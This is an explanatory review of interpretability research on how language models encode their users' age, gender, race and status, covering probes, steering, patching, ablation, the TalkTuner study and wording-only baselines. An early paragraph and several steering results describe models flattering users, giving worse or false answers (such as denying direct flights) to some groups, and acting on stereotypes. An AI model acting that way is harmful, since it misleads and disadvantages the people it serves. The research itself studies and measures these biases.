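# How Language Models Represent Their Users and Their Users' Goals

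## What it means for a language model to represent its user

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. In a chatbot, the text is a conversation between a person, called the user, and an assistant, whose lines the model writes. Users seldom say who they are, yet the answers they receive vary with their apparent age, education, nationality or purpose. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, look for the source of that variation. They hope to find a user model, which is whatever the network encodes about the user in its internal numbers and uses in answering. The user model is part of the network's ordinary computation, not a separate program or stored profile.

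In an example from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model gives the rate against the euro. If the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the model gives the rate for Japan. In the first case, the network may estimate that the user is French and use that estimate to answer. Or words about Paris may simply make "euro" a more likely next word, without the network representing the user at all.

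The difference matters because a network that estimates who its user is can give worse answers to some groups, flatter people by agreeing with views it predicts they hold, or give a wrong answer to someone unlikely to check it. Readers could not detect any of this from a single transcript. An AI meant to serve one particular person's intentions would also need an internal representation that distinguishes that person from others.

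### Where the term comes from

The term "user model" in this sense goes back to *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), a speculative essay on interface design. Portuguese usually forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. In one conversation in Portuguese, ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user, even while giving advice on formal clothes, and switched to feminine forms when the user mentioned wearing a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the network held a feature for the user's gender and that the mention of a dress had changed it. They conceded that the switch alone proved little, since any predictor with a long enough memory would pick up the same statistics, and that they had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. Both later contributed to *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational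 AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which offered such evidence for Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open chatbot model from Meta.

Viégas and Wattenberg used the term "user model" broadly. It covers facts such as age and country, and also judgments about the user, like the one behind a Bing chatbot's complaint "You have not been a good user". It is broader than "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else thinks, because much of what a chatbot might encode about a person is not a mental state. They did not assume that a user model would be coherent or even stable.

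They distinguish the user model from the "System Model", the network's model of itself, which might include whether it is writing fiction or fact. The persona a chatbot adopts, such as a patient tutor or a pirate, is part of the System Model. The two models are easy to confuse in practice. If a researcher finds a representation of "French" in the network, it could describe the person asking about exchange rates or the voice in which the network is about to reply, and only further experiments can show which.

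### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in Llama-2-Chat 13B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, every layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its output to what was there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, writes this as

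$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_{\ell}$ is the sum of the first two terms. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. The running total $h$ is the residual stream. "Activations" is the general word for the numbers a network computes at each layer and token, the residual stream among them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

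Because each layer adds to earlier layers' output instead of overwriting it, information from an early layer stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. An experimenter can also add a vector. In the exchange-rate conversation, the user never writes "euro" or "France". Attention has to carry the information that makes an answer in euros more likely from the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" to the end of the question, where the reply begins. Researchers looking for a user model therefore tend to examine the last few tokens before the answer.

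### Four ways to examine the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the user from activations. To build one for nationality, a researcher would collect conversations with French, Japanese and other users, record the residual stream $x$ at a fixed point in each, and fit a list of weights $\theta$ so that

$$p = \sigma(\langle x, \theta\rangle)$$

comes out near 1 for French users and near 0 for everyone else. The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products; $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues took their readings at the end of an appended phrase, "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, or education), where any guess the network has should be ready for use. A high score on new conversations shows that a very simple rule can recover the attribute from the activations.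 It leaves open whether later layers make any use of it, and whether the network has done more than carry the words "Eiffel Tower" forward.

Steering tests whether a model uses a representation. The experimenter replaces $x$ with $x + N v$, where $v$ is a direction that supposedly stands for some attribute and $N$ sets the strength, and observes what the model writes. If adding a "Japanese user" direction to the Eiffel Tower conversation turned euros into yen while the conversation's text stayed the same, the direction would have the predicted kind of effect. The experiment needs controls, because a large enough change in any direction disturbs a network. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang et al., 2026) added random vectors of matched size to the activations of Qwen3-8B, and 27% of the model's answers about its user changed. Steering also shows only that a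 direction can affect the output, not that the network ordinarily uses that direction to reach its answer.

In activation patching, the experimenter takes the replacement activations from another run. The model reads two conversations that differ only in the landmark, and the experimenter copies the activations at one layer and token from the Shibuya run into the Eiffel run. If the answer changes from euros to yen, the activations at that layer and token carry the effect. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used this method in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* to find the layers through which slang or cultural references alter a model's film recommendations. Patching is good for locating an effect but poor for identifying the information responsible, because the copied vector contains everything that differs between the two runs, including both the user's likely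 country and the city under discussion.

Probes and steering vectors usually start from an attribute that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

with most of the coefficients $a_i$ at zero and $b$ a constant offset. Each entry $d_i$ is called a feature, and people label it by reading the passages that activate it. The dictionary for the Eiffel Tower conversation might contain a feature for French landmarks, one for French users, both or neither. The method can therefore turn up categories that nobody thought to probe for. The labels remain human interpretations, though, and a feature that lights up on French users may play no part in the answer until someone edits it and finds that it does.

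### Ground truth, elicited belief and revealed belief

Suppose the person asking about the dollar is in fact a student in Osaka who has been reading about Paris. Three different things could now go by the name of "the user's country". The ground-truth attribute is what is actually so, here Japan. The elicited belief is what the model answers to a direct question such as "Where do you think I live?", and the reply might be France, Japan or a polite refusal. The revealed belief is what the model's ordinary answers presuppose, and the rate in euros presupposes France. ("Belief" is shorthand for a regularity in what the model writes, with no claim about inner experience.)

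What a model says about its user often differs from what its activations encode. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat directly for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations, and it declined to guess socioeconomic status in 37%. A probe on the same model's activations read gender with 94% accuracy. In one conversation that they traced layer by layer, the intermediate layers already favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it. Such refusals probably result from training the model to be polite, which makes its stated beliefs a poor guide to what it represents about sensitive attributes. Models can also use an attribute without stating it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that two model families, OLMo and Gemma, sometimes gave answers that clearly took a user's age into account but didn't mention it.

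A model's behaviour can reveal a belief about its user that differs from the ground truth. Chen and colleagues let 19 people chat with a version of the system that displayed the probe's readings. One man, who had given no explicit information about his gender, kept receiving suggestions for dresses while the display showed him as female. The reading was wrong about his gender but consistent with the chatbot's behaviour. A researcher who scores probes only against survey answers would count it as an error, even though it is more useful than the man's actual gender for predicting what the model will write next.

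Both kinds of belief are awkward to measure. Holmov and colleagues elicit beliefs with multiple-choice questions, in several wordings and with the options rotated, and average the probabilities the model assigns to each option. This yields a clean distribution, but it forces the model to choose among categories the researchers wrote. Choi and colleagues measure revealed beliefs by adding follow-up requests to a conversation and having a second language model judge what assumptions about the user each reply reflects. However, the requests can create the belief. For example, when asked to write a story about the user, Llama 3.1 almost always made the character female.

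The euro answer might reflect a belief about where the user is going on holiday rather than where they live. Asking where to renew a driving licence, one of the follow-ups that Choi and colleagues use, is a better test because tourists do not renew their licences in Paris.

### Four tests for a concept of a person

One of these methods could identify a representation that only reflects vocabulary or stereotype. To count as a concept of a person, a representation should pass four tests. It should carry information beyond the user's wording, causally affect the model's output, be coherent, and transfer to new contexts. Published experiments include at least one success and one failure on each test.

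The test for surplus over wording is whether a probe on the network's activations scores higher than a simple classifier that sees only surface wording. The test cannot require information about the user that the text lacks, because the network computes its activations from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the simple classifier's score the floor and the distance from there to the best possible score the headroom. Outside the study of users, probes for whether a statement is true clearly pass. After training on comparisons of numbers, they reach 0.97 accuracy on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier working from the wording is at chance, 0.49. The user probes of Chen and colleagues fail. They score 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier using short sequences of words and characters from the same conversations already scores 0.92 to 0.98. This does not show that the network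 lacks a user model, because language models wrote those conversations under instructions to make the attribute show, which left almost no headroom for a user model to make a difference.

A language model makes causal use of a representation only if changing the representation changes the model's behaviour as predicted. Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat towards opposite values of an attribute, such as high and low socioeconomic status, on 30 questions for each of four attributes. GPT-4 compared the paired answers and matched them to the intended user in 93% to 100% of cases. Some of the effects were ones no user would want. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered direct and connecting flights, but when the user was set to low status, it said there were no direct flights. However, a good reading of a model's representation of its user does not guarantee that editing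 the representation will change behaviour. Choi and colleagues trained a second language model to answer questions about a first model's activations. In the version that read a single middle layer, they could edit the activations until the second model reported a different user, while the first model behaved much as before.

To be coherent, a representation of the user must assign its attributes to one person, keep them separate from information about other people in the conversation, and stay stable from turn to turn. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) asked whether a chatbot has "a world model or a word model". They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated the comparison with makes from Kia upwards. If the chatbot were only associating words, it would represent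 the user as equally rich in both sentences. They concluded that the probe for socioeconomic status distinguishes the user from George's friend, which is promising, though they presented the result in a lecture and for only one attribute. Stability across turns looks worse, as three of the 19 participants in the study by Chen and colleagues noticed that the displayed user model changed frequently and lost what they had told it at the start.

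Editing one attribute of the user can also change the model's answers about others, which makes coherence hard to judge. When Holmov and colleagues edited one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answers about that attribute flipped 78% of the time, and its answers about the other twelve flipped 37% of the time on average. A coherent picture of a person might require some of this spillover, since a different level of education should change the estimate of income. But spillover from stereotypes would look the same in this average.

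Transfer means that the representation holds across topics, formats and kinds of cue. Chen and colleagues trained a gender probe only on synthetic chats, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on comments by 3,044 Reddit users, where chance is 0.5. This shows transfer to a new format, but it doesn't prove surplus, because the wording of Reddit comments can also reveal gender. Holmov and colleagues found a case where transfer was much weaker. They trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user, then tested them on natural conversations against the model's own elicited beliefs. The score for Llama 3.1 dropped from 0.99 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Part of the drop may come from the change in what counts as a correct answer, but probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both kinds of text. A probe that has learned to spot users who write "I am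 French" may be of little help with a user who has only mentioned the Eiffel Tower.

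## Probing and steering demographic attributes

Language models can often tell what kind of person wrote a text, and early evidence for this came from their answers alone. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on essays that OKCupid users had written for their dating profiles in 2012. The model read about 300 words by each person and inferred attributes such as gender, which the researchers checked against the profiles. GPT-3.5 gave the right gender for 86% of users, the right ethnicity for 82% and the right level of education for 79%. A baseline using only how common each group was scored 50%, 60% and 56%. Discarding profiles with words that revealed gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%, so explicit giveaways explain little of that result.

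The results for age and sexuality were weaker. GPT-3.5 was right about sexuality in 67% of cases, while the baseline reached 93% because most users were straight. GPT-3.5 also had a worse Brier score, 0.42 compared with the baseline's 0.29. This score adds up the squared gaps between predicted probabilities and the truth, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. After a statistical recalibration, the model's score improved to 0.18, so its answers contained more information about sexuality than the raw probabilities suggested. The researchers reasoned that a model this confident about an author's gender probably represents it internally, and proposed looking for that representation. In a note added in June 2024, they credited Chen and colleagues with some of that work.

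### Training probes on role-played users

Training a probe requires conversations labelled with facts about the user. Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations. Each prompt assigned the user an attribute and included an instruction such as "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The conversations cover four age groups, two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the conversations and agreed with the assigned label in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. GPT-4 could not determine education unless the conversation mentioned it outright. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

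For every layer of Llama-2-Chat 13B, the team trained separate probes to distinguish each category from the others, using 80% of the conversations for training and the rest for testing. One set, the reading probes, uses the activations at the end of the appended phrase "I think the age of this user is", where the model is about to name an age group. The other set, the control probes, uses the activations at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer the user. The table gives each set's best accuracy and its success rate when the team used its weights as steering vectors.

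| Attribute | Reading probe, accuracy | Control probe, accuracy | Reading probe, steering success | Control probe, steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Probe accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the late ones, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes pick up more than the raw text. The inference is weak, because later layers could make scattered words easier to read by combining them into one vector, without estimating anything about a person.

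### Steering Llama-2-Chat

The steering experiment added the control probe's weights, at strength 8, to the residual stream in layers 20 to 29 for every token of the answer. For the reading probes, the team moved the activations by the same distance. The control probes steered better on all four attributes, although they were slightly less accurate as classifiers. One possible reason is that they were trained on activations from the network preparing to carry out many different requests, whereas the reading probes were trained on activations from it completing a single sentence about the user. A plot of the activations for older users also suggests that moving along the reading direction pushes them outside their normal range, which may be another reason. However, the reading probe recognised gender much better on Reddit comments, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 against 0.70 for the control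 probe. The best direction for detecting an attribute may therefore not be the best one for changing behaviour.

Steering changed both the tone and the content of answers. When steered to treat the user as having little schooling, the model described DNA as "a special book" of instructions, and when steered to treat the user as an older adult, it recommended foods that help prevent diabetes and heart disease. Stronger steering toward high status raised the prices of the cars and New York apartments it suggested. Steering also changed what the model presented as fact. The unsteered model offered direct flights to Hawaii to a user who had said they lived in Los Angeles, but the steered model told the user there were none.

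The success rates should be compared with 50%, the score expected from guessing, because GPT-4 only had to tell apart two answers steered towards opposite ends of an attribute. The test doesn't measure how much either answer differs from the unsteered one. Many of the questions are also on topics where answers are likely to differ between users, such as how to shave facial hair or how to stay independent with age. The team didn't compare the results with steering in random directions, but random steering is very unlikely to have led GPT-4 to match the answers to the intended users more than 90% of the time.

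### The TalkTuner dashboard

Chen and colleagues built the probes into TalkTuner, a chat interface with a dashboard next to the conversation. The dashboard shows the current reading and a percentage for each attribute. A user who disagrees can pin an attribute to another value, and the system then steers the model and regenerates its answer. The team tested TalkTuner with 11 women and 8 men, most of them students or researchers, who asked for advice on a party outfit, a holiday itinerary and an exercise plan.

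After six turns, the probes' readings matched participants' self-reported age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The errors for women seemed to follow gender stereotypes. The probes classified one woman as a man with some schooling after she told the chatbot "I don't own any dresses", and did the same to another who asked for camping ideas. They classified a third as male after she mentioned enjoying outdoor activities. Only six women had conversations longer than four turns, so the gap in accuracy may be due to chance.

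Participants used the controls to look for bias, and nearly half found some. When one participant lowered the socioeconomic status setting, the chatbot shortened a ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. Three participants received longer and more detailed answers with gender set to male, and one woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer did not match her own profile. Five were uncomfortable that the chatbot was inferring their demographics, and seven worried about privacy. Participants still wanted to see the readings, rating their desire to do so 6.1 out of 7 on average.

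### Stereotype against stated identity

A probe that classifies a woman without dresses as a man may have learned this error from its training data. Chen and colleagues used conversations written by language models, which conveyed a user's gender largely through stereotypes, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of a stereotype from that of other information about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* controlled for stereotypes by using templates. A simulated user opens with a greeting, either neutral or with a stated identity ("Hello, I'm a woman"), and then makes six requests about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some items are neutral, such as bread or watching movies. Others are stereotypes taken mostly from social science articles, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. The researchers ran 14,000 of these conversations, covering 13 groups, with Gemma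 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, three openly available models from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI.

The study trained its probes on the greetings alone and included a "no information" category, so the probes never saw a stereotype in training. They reached 100% accuracy, which means little because the greetings name the identity. The harder question is whether the probes can infer identity from a conversation that doesn't state it. The study also checked which group name was the model's most probable completion of "I think the race of this user is", and which groups the model mentioned when the user asked direct questions ("What is my race?") or indirect ones (a request for a story about a festival "from my culture").

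The next table shows how often the probes predicted each group after six requests from a user who had not stated an identity. The first figure in each cell is for neutral items, and the second is for items stereotypical of that group.

| Group | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7% → 99% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic | 0% → 89% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 5% |
| Black | 28% → 87% | 0% → 13% | 0% → 0% |
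| White | 8% → 26% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Female | 36% → 93% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
| Male | 61% → 72% | 0% → 11% | 2% → 11% |
| Teenager | 0% → 42% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 1% |
| High socioeconomic status | 19% → 66% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Gemma's large figures are hard to trust because its probes were unreliable even without stereotypes. After six requests about things like bread and water, they classified the user as female or male in 96% of cases, when the correct reading was "no information". The zeros for OLMo are also unreliable. Stereotypically female items did not change its probe's reading, yet they raised the share of conversations in which a female term was the most probable completion from 16% to 74%. The evidence is more consistent for Hispanic stereotypes in Llama. The probe's reading rose to 54%, the share of conversations in which a Hispanic term was the most probable completion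 rose from under 1% to 75%, and the share of indirect answers that mentioned the group rose from 0% to 34%. When users asked directly, none of the three models named the stereotyped group in more than 2.4% of final answers.

These results could reflect the topic of conversation rather than an estimate of the user. For example, after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, Llama put Korean street food and K-pop in the user's festival story, but the items alone could explain that. Conversations in which the user states an identity that contradicts the stereotypes are more informative, because the statement makes it unnecessary to infer the identity from stereotypes.

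Gemma's probe often failed to return the identity a user had stated. When users introduced themselves as white and then mentioned stereotypically Asian items, it returned "white" in 32% of cases and "Asian" in 68%. With neutral items, it had returned "white" every time. For men who discussed stereotypically female interests, its correct readings fell from nearly 100% to 56%. Llama's probe still returned the stated race in most combinations but was less stable on gender. For women with stereotypically male interests, its correct readings fell from 91% to 55%, and "male" readings rose to 39%. For men with stereotypically female interests, the correct readings from OLMo's probe fell from 81% to 42%, but it never returned "female".

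The errors also appeared in Gemma's answers. In 8% to 26% of its answers to indirect questions about gender, Gemma mentioned only the stereotyped gender and not the stated one. Once someone has stated their gender, a hobby is very weak evidence about it, and a coherent concept of a person would give the hobby almost no weight. Gemma's readings look more like a sum of cues, in which six stereotypical items can outweigh one plain statement.

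### Correcting the reading

The researchers then tried to correct this by adding the probe's weights for the stated identity to ten of the later layers, which mostly worked. For men with stereotypically female interests, a male term was the most probable completion in 100% of Gemma conversations, up from 51%, and 81% of indirect answers mentioned only men, up from 46%. For white users with stereotypically Hispanic interests, 91% of OLMo's indirect answers mentioned the stated identity, up from 12%. Non-binary users of Llama benefited least, since the most probable completion matched their identity in only 53% to 55% of conversations after steering. For Hispanic users, steering made Llama's answers mention their identity less often.

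One example suggests that these steering directions contain vocabulary as well as identity. When the team steered Gemma towards "male" and asked for a story about the user's favourite hobby, the stories were normal at moderate strengths. At a strength well beyond the value the team had chosen, the hero sat in his "working son", and at the highest strength the text became a loop of phrases about a son. Male users in the probe's training data had introduced themselves with phrases such as "a son".

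Steering towards "no information" was much less successful. It was meant to stop the models from guessing the identity of users who hadn't stated one, but Llama's indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group more often for Hispanic stereotypes (42%, up from 34%), as did OLMo's for Black stereotypes (44%, up from 33%). Gemma improved slightly on gender. The "no information" direction comes from greetings such as "Hi, how are you?", so adding it may make the activations resemble those for a bare greeting without removing the effect of the stereotypes.

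### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering and removal (ablation) test different things. Suppose $v$ is a direction of length 1 for "female user", and $c = \langle x, v\rangle$ measures how much of it the activations $x$ contain. Steering adds $N$ to $c$, whatever the value of $c$ was. If the model then recommends dresses, the direction is sufficient to produce the effect, because later layers respond to it. The experiment doesn't show that $c$ normally differs between women and men, or that the model uses it when nobody interferes. For example, Llama-2-Chat might recommend dresses when an experimenter adds a large amount of $v$, but ordinarily recommend them because the user mentioned a skirt, through a route that bypasses $v$.

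Ablation subtracts the direction from the activations of an ordinary conversation,

$$x' = x - c\,v$$

so that nothing of $v$ remains. If the recommendations become less tailored, the model was relying on what $v$ carried. A negative result proves less, since the network may hold the same information in other directions or at other tokens. As with steering, a positive result needs a random direction as a control.

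Chen and colleagues used only steering, as did *Reading Between the Prompts*. Their experiments show that probe directions can make a model treat its user as a member of some group, but not whether the model relies on those directions in normal use. Yan and colleagues tested for that reliance with ablation.

### Removing the effect of a cue

Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write two versions of a dialogue for each of 50 scenarios. Both versions follow the same outline and end with a request for five films. In one, the user hints at an identity without stating it, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, or by using the slang phrase "no cap". The other replaces these hints with neutral remarks. The team measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between the versions, and what share of the films GPT-4o associated with the group the hints suggested.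 A human annotator agreed with 80% of GPT-4o's labels.

Across five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, hints that the user was Black or a child changed every model's recommendations, while hints that the user was white changed no model's. Hints about seven of the nine groups tested produced a significant shift in Llama-3-8B, compared with four in Qwen3-8B.

The team located the effect by activation patching, copying the last token's activations from the cued dialogue into the neutral one, a layer at a time. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those from the two unpatched runs. Leaving out a small constant, the score for layer $\ell$ is

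$$\mathrm{NIE}_\ell = 1 - \frac{D(p_{\text{patched}},\, p_{\text{cued}})}{D(p_{\text{neutral}},\, p_{\text{cued}})}$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. A score of 1 means that the copied activations reproduce the whole effect of the cues, and 0 means that they reproduce none of it. Like steering, patching shows sufficiency, but it has the advantage of using activations that the model itself produced in response to a conversation.

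In the ten highest-scoring layers, the team measured how much the activations differed between the cued and neutral versions of each dialogue. Larger differences correlated with larger changes in the films. For Black cues, the correlation with the change in plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models, and the highest for any group was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama. For white cues, which had no effect on behaviour, the correlation never exceeded 0.34. These correlations are weak evidence of reliance, because the team had chosen the layers for how well they transmitted the effect.

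For the ablation, Yan and colleagues averaged the cued-minus-neutral differences over all dialogues to get one direction each for race, gender and age. They removed these directions from a few layers of three models while the models answered users who had dropped two kinds of hint, such as race and age. A setting $\alpha$ controlled how much they subtracted:

$$x' = x - \alpha\, c\, v$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this is exact removal. At $\alpha = 5$, the remaining amount is $-4c$, four times the original size in the opposite direction, so the experiment combines removal with steering. The largest effects in the study come from high settings like this. Removing the gender direction from Mistral-7B at $\alpha = 5$ lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169, or almost one film per five-film list.

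Exact removal had smaller effects. The plots moved away from those typical of the cued group in 11 of the 18 combinations of model, pair of cues and target, but the share of films associated with the target attribute fell significantly in only three. The largest drop was 0.059, about a third of a film per list, when the team removed the race direction from Qwen3-8B for users with race and age cues. As a control, they subtracted equally large amounts of a random direction. The share of race-associated films didn't fall, and the plots moved by 0.015 on a scale of semantic distance, compared with 0.079 when the race direction was removed. Accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Qwen3-8B therefore does rely on the race direction here, though only for part of the effect. The effects for the other models and attributes were weaker or absent, possibly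 because a single averaged direction misses much of what each dialogue contributes.

Instructing the model to ignore demographics was usually less effective than ablation. On Qwen3-8B, ablation at $\alpha = 5$ changed the plots up to 9.2 times as much as the instruction did, and on Mistral the instruction sometimes moved the recommendations closer to the stereotype. But ablation was not always selective. Even at the most effective strength for each combination, it significantly reduced the share of films associated with the target attribute in only seven of 18 combinations. The share associated with the other attribute stayed stable in only three of those seven. In Qwen3-8B, removing race lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.130 and the share of age-associated films by 0.104.

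The two attributes are easier to tell apart in the activations than in the recommendations. When a dialogue contained both race and gender cues, the change in Llama's activations was roughly 0.84 times the change from the race cues alone plus 0.80 times the change from the gender cues alone. Weighted sums like this left 30% to 42% of the combined change unexplained across models and pairs. In the three models the team checked, the change in the recommended films was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes. Part of this shortfall may occur because a list of five films has limited room for two kinds of tailoring.

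The ablation also does not establish that the removed direction describes the user. A dialogue that mentions a Kwanzaa celebration differs from its neutral version in topic as well as in what it suggests about the user, and a model might recommend films about Black families because of the topic alone. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not separate these explanations. Separating them would require dialogues that keep the topic but change the person, such as one in which the user is buying a gift for a neighbour's Kwanzaa party.

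## How much of a probe's score the wording alone explains

Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the direction they removed represented the user or the topic of the conversation. The same doubt applies to probes. When a probe classifies a user as female from the model's activations, it may be detecting the model's estimate of the user's gender, or only traces of words that women used more often in the probe's training conversations.

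### Why a high score can mislead

A probe can score well even when the network has no concept of a person. The wording may reveal the answer, so that counting how often each word appears would work just as well. The probe may learn the task from its labelled examples and use the activations only as a detailed record of the input. Or the network may encode the information but never use it.

Researchers studying grammar in neural networks developed controls for some of these problems before anyone probed chatbots for information about their users. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can predict only by memorising it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is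 much weaker evidence about the activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense was useless for the task. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information about linguistic properties from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Deleting information about detailed parts of speech cut it to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56%.

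Chen and colleagues used linear probes and tested them on conversations held out from training, which limits memorisation. The ablation by Yan and colleagues is similar to amnesic probing but simpler. But none of these controls shows how well a classifier could score from the wording alone, without access to the network.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg measures this by comparing every probe score with the floor, which comes from a restricted description of the input that the researcher declares in advance, and the ceiling, the best score possible from everything the network received. $U$ is the share of the headroom between them that the probe recovers:

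$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The probe does no better than the restricted description when $U = 0$, and it predicts as well as the input allows when $U = 1$. $U$ can be negative because the activations at one token may not preserve all the information in the text.

For conversations, Garg's restricted description consists of n-grams (single words, pairs of words, and strings of two to four characters), with less weight on those that appear in many conversations. In principle, these contain nearly all the information in the text, but the floor is limited by how much a classifier can learn from them using only the probe's training examples. The headroom is therefore the room left for what the network adds, either from knowledge it gained in its own training or by computing something from the conversation.

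Nobody knows the true ceiling for user attributes, so Garg sets it to 1. This makes a positive $U$ too low if even a perfect reader would sometimes be wrong about the user. A better text classifier, though, would raise the floor and lower $U$.

For gender, the reading probe of Chen and colleagues scored 0.94 and the floor is 0.92:

$$U = \frac{0.94 - 0.92}{1 - 0.92} = 0.25$$

For education, the probe scored 0.96 and the floor is 0.97:

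$$U = \frac{0.96 - 0.97}{1 - 0.97} \approx -0.33$$

Garg's own values, calculated from unrounded scores, are 0.27 and −0.24. Rounding matters this much because the headroom is tiny. Uncertainty about the floor matters even more, because the floor's 95% interval for gender runs from 0.89 to 0.94, which would put $U$ anywhere from 0.45 down to 0. Chen and colleagues scored the gender probe on 480 conversations, so its lead of two percentage points over the floor is about ten conversations.

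### The floor for user attributes

Garg computed floors for all four attributes from the conversations that Chen and colleagues released.

| Attribute | Floor (95% interval) | Floor, user's messages only | Reading probe | Control probe | $U$, reading | $U$, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
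| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because Chen and colleagues reported whichever layer scored best on the test conversations, while Garg chose the text classifier on separate ones. The floor is nearly the same when the classifier is given only the user's messages, so the classifier does not depend on clues in the assistant's replies.

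Some of those clues are probably habits of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, its score fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. (The released data contain no Llama-2-Chat conversations about education.) Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the generating model's style. That explanation fits the results for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations scored 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, though, the same classifier scored only 0.77, so the explanation doesn't fit. Gender seems to be harder to infer from Llama-2-Chat's conversations whichever model's conversations the classifier trains on.

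The age labels also suggest that generators have their own ways of writing each age group. GPT-4's labels matched the assigned group in 88% of conversations, and most of its errors were between neighbouring groups such as children and adolescents. The n-gram classifier was right in 98%. Unlike GPT-4, the classifier had labelled examples to learn from, so it could learn how each generator writes an "adolescent". The probe also scored 98% and may have learned the same thing.

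### Where probes clear the floor

Some probes score well above the floor in Garg's method, which is the score that spelling alone achieves. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. For places around the world, the floor is 0.61, since names carry clues to their language and region. The probes reached 0.88 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 on the 70-billion one, which is 70% and 77% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. Within New York City, where place names often include a borough or a street number, the floor is 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36. These scores give no reason to believe that the network holds a map of the city.

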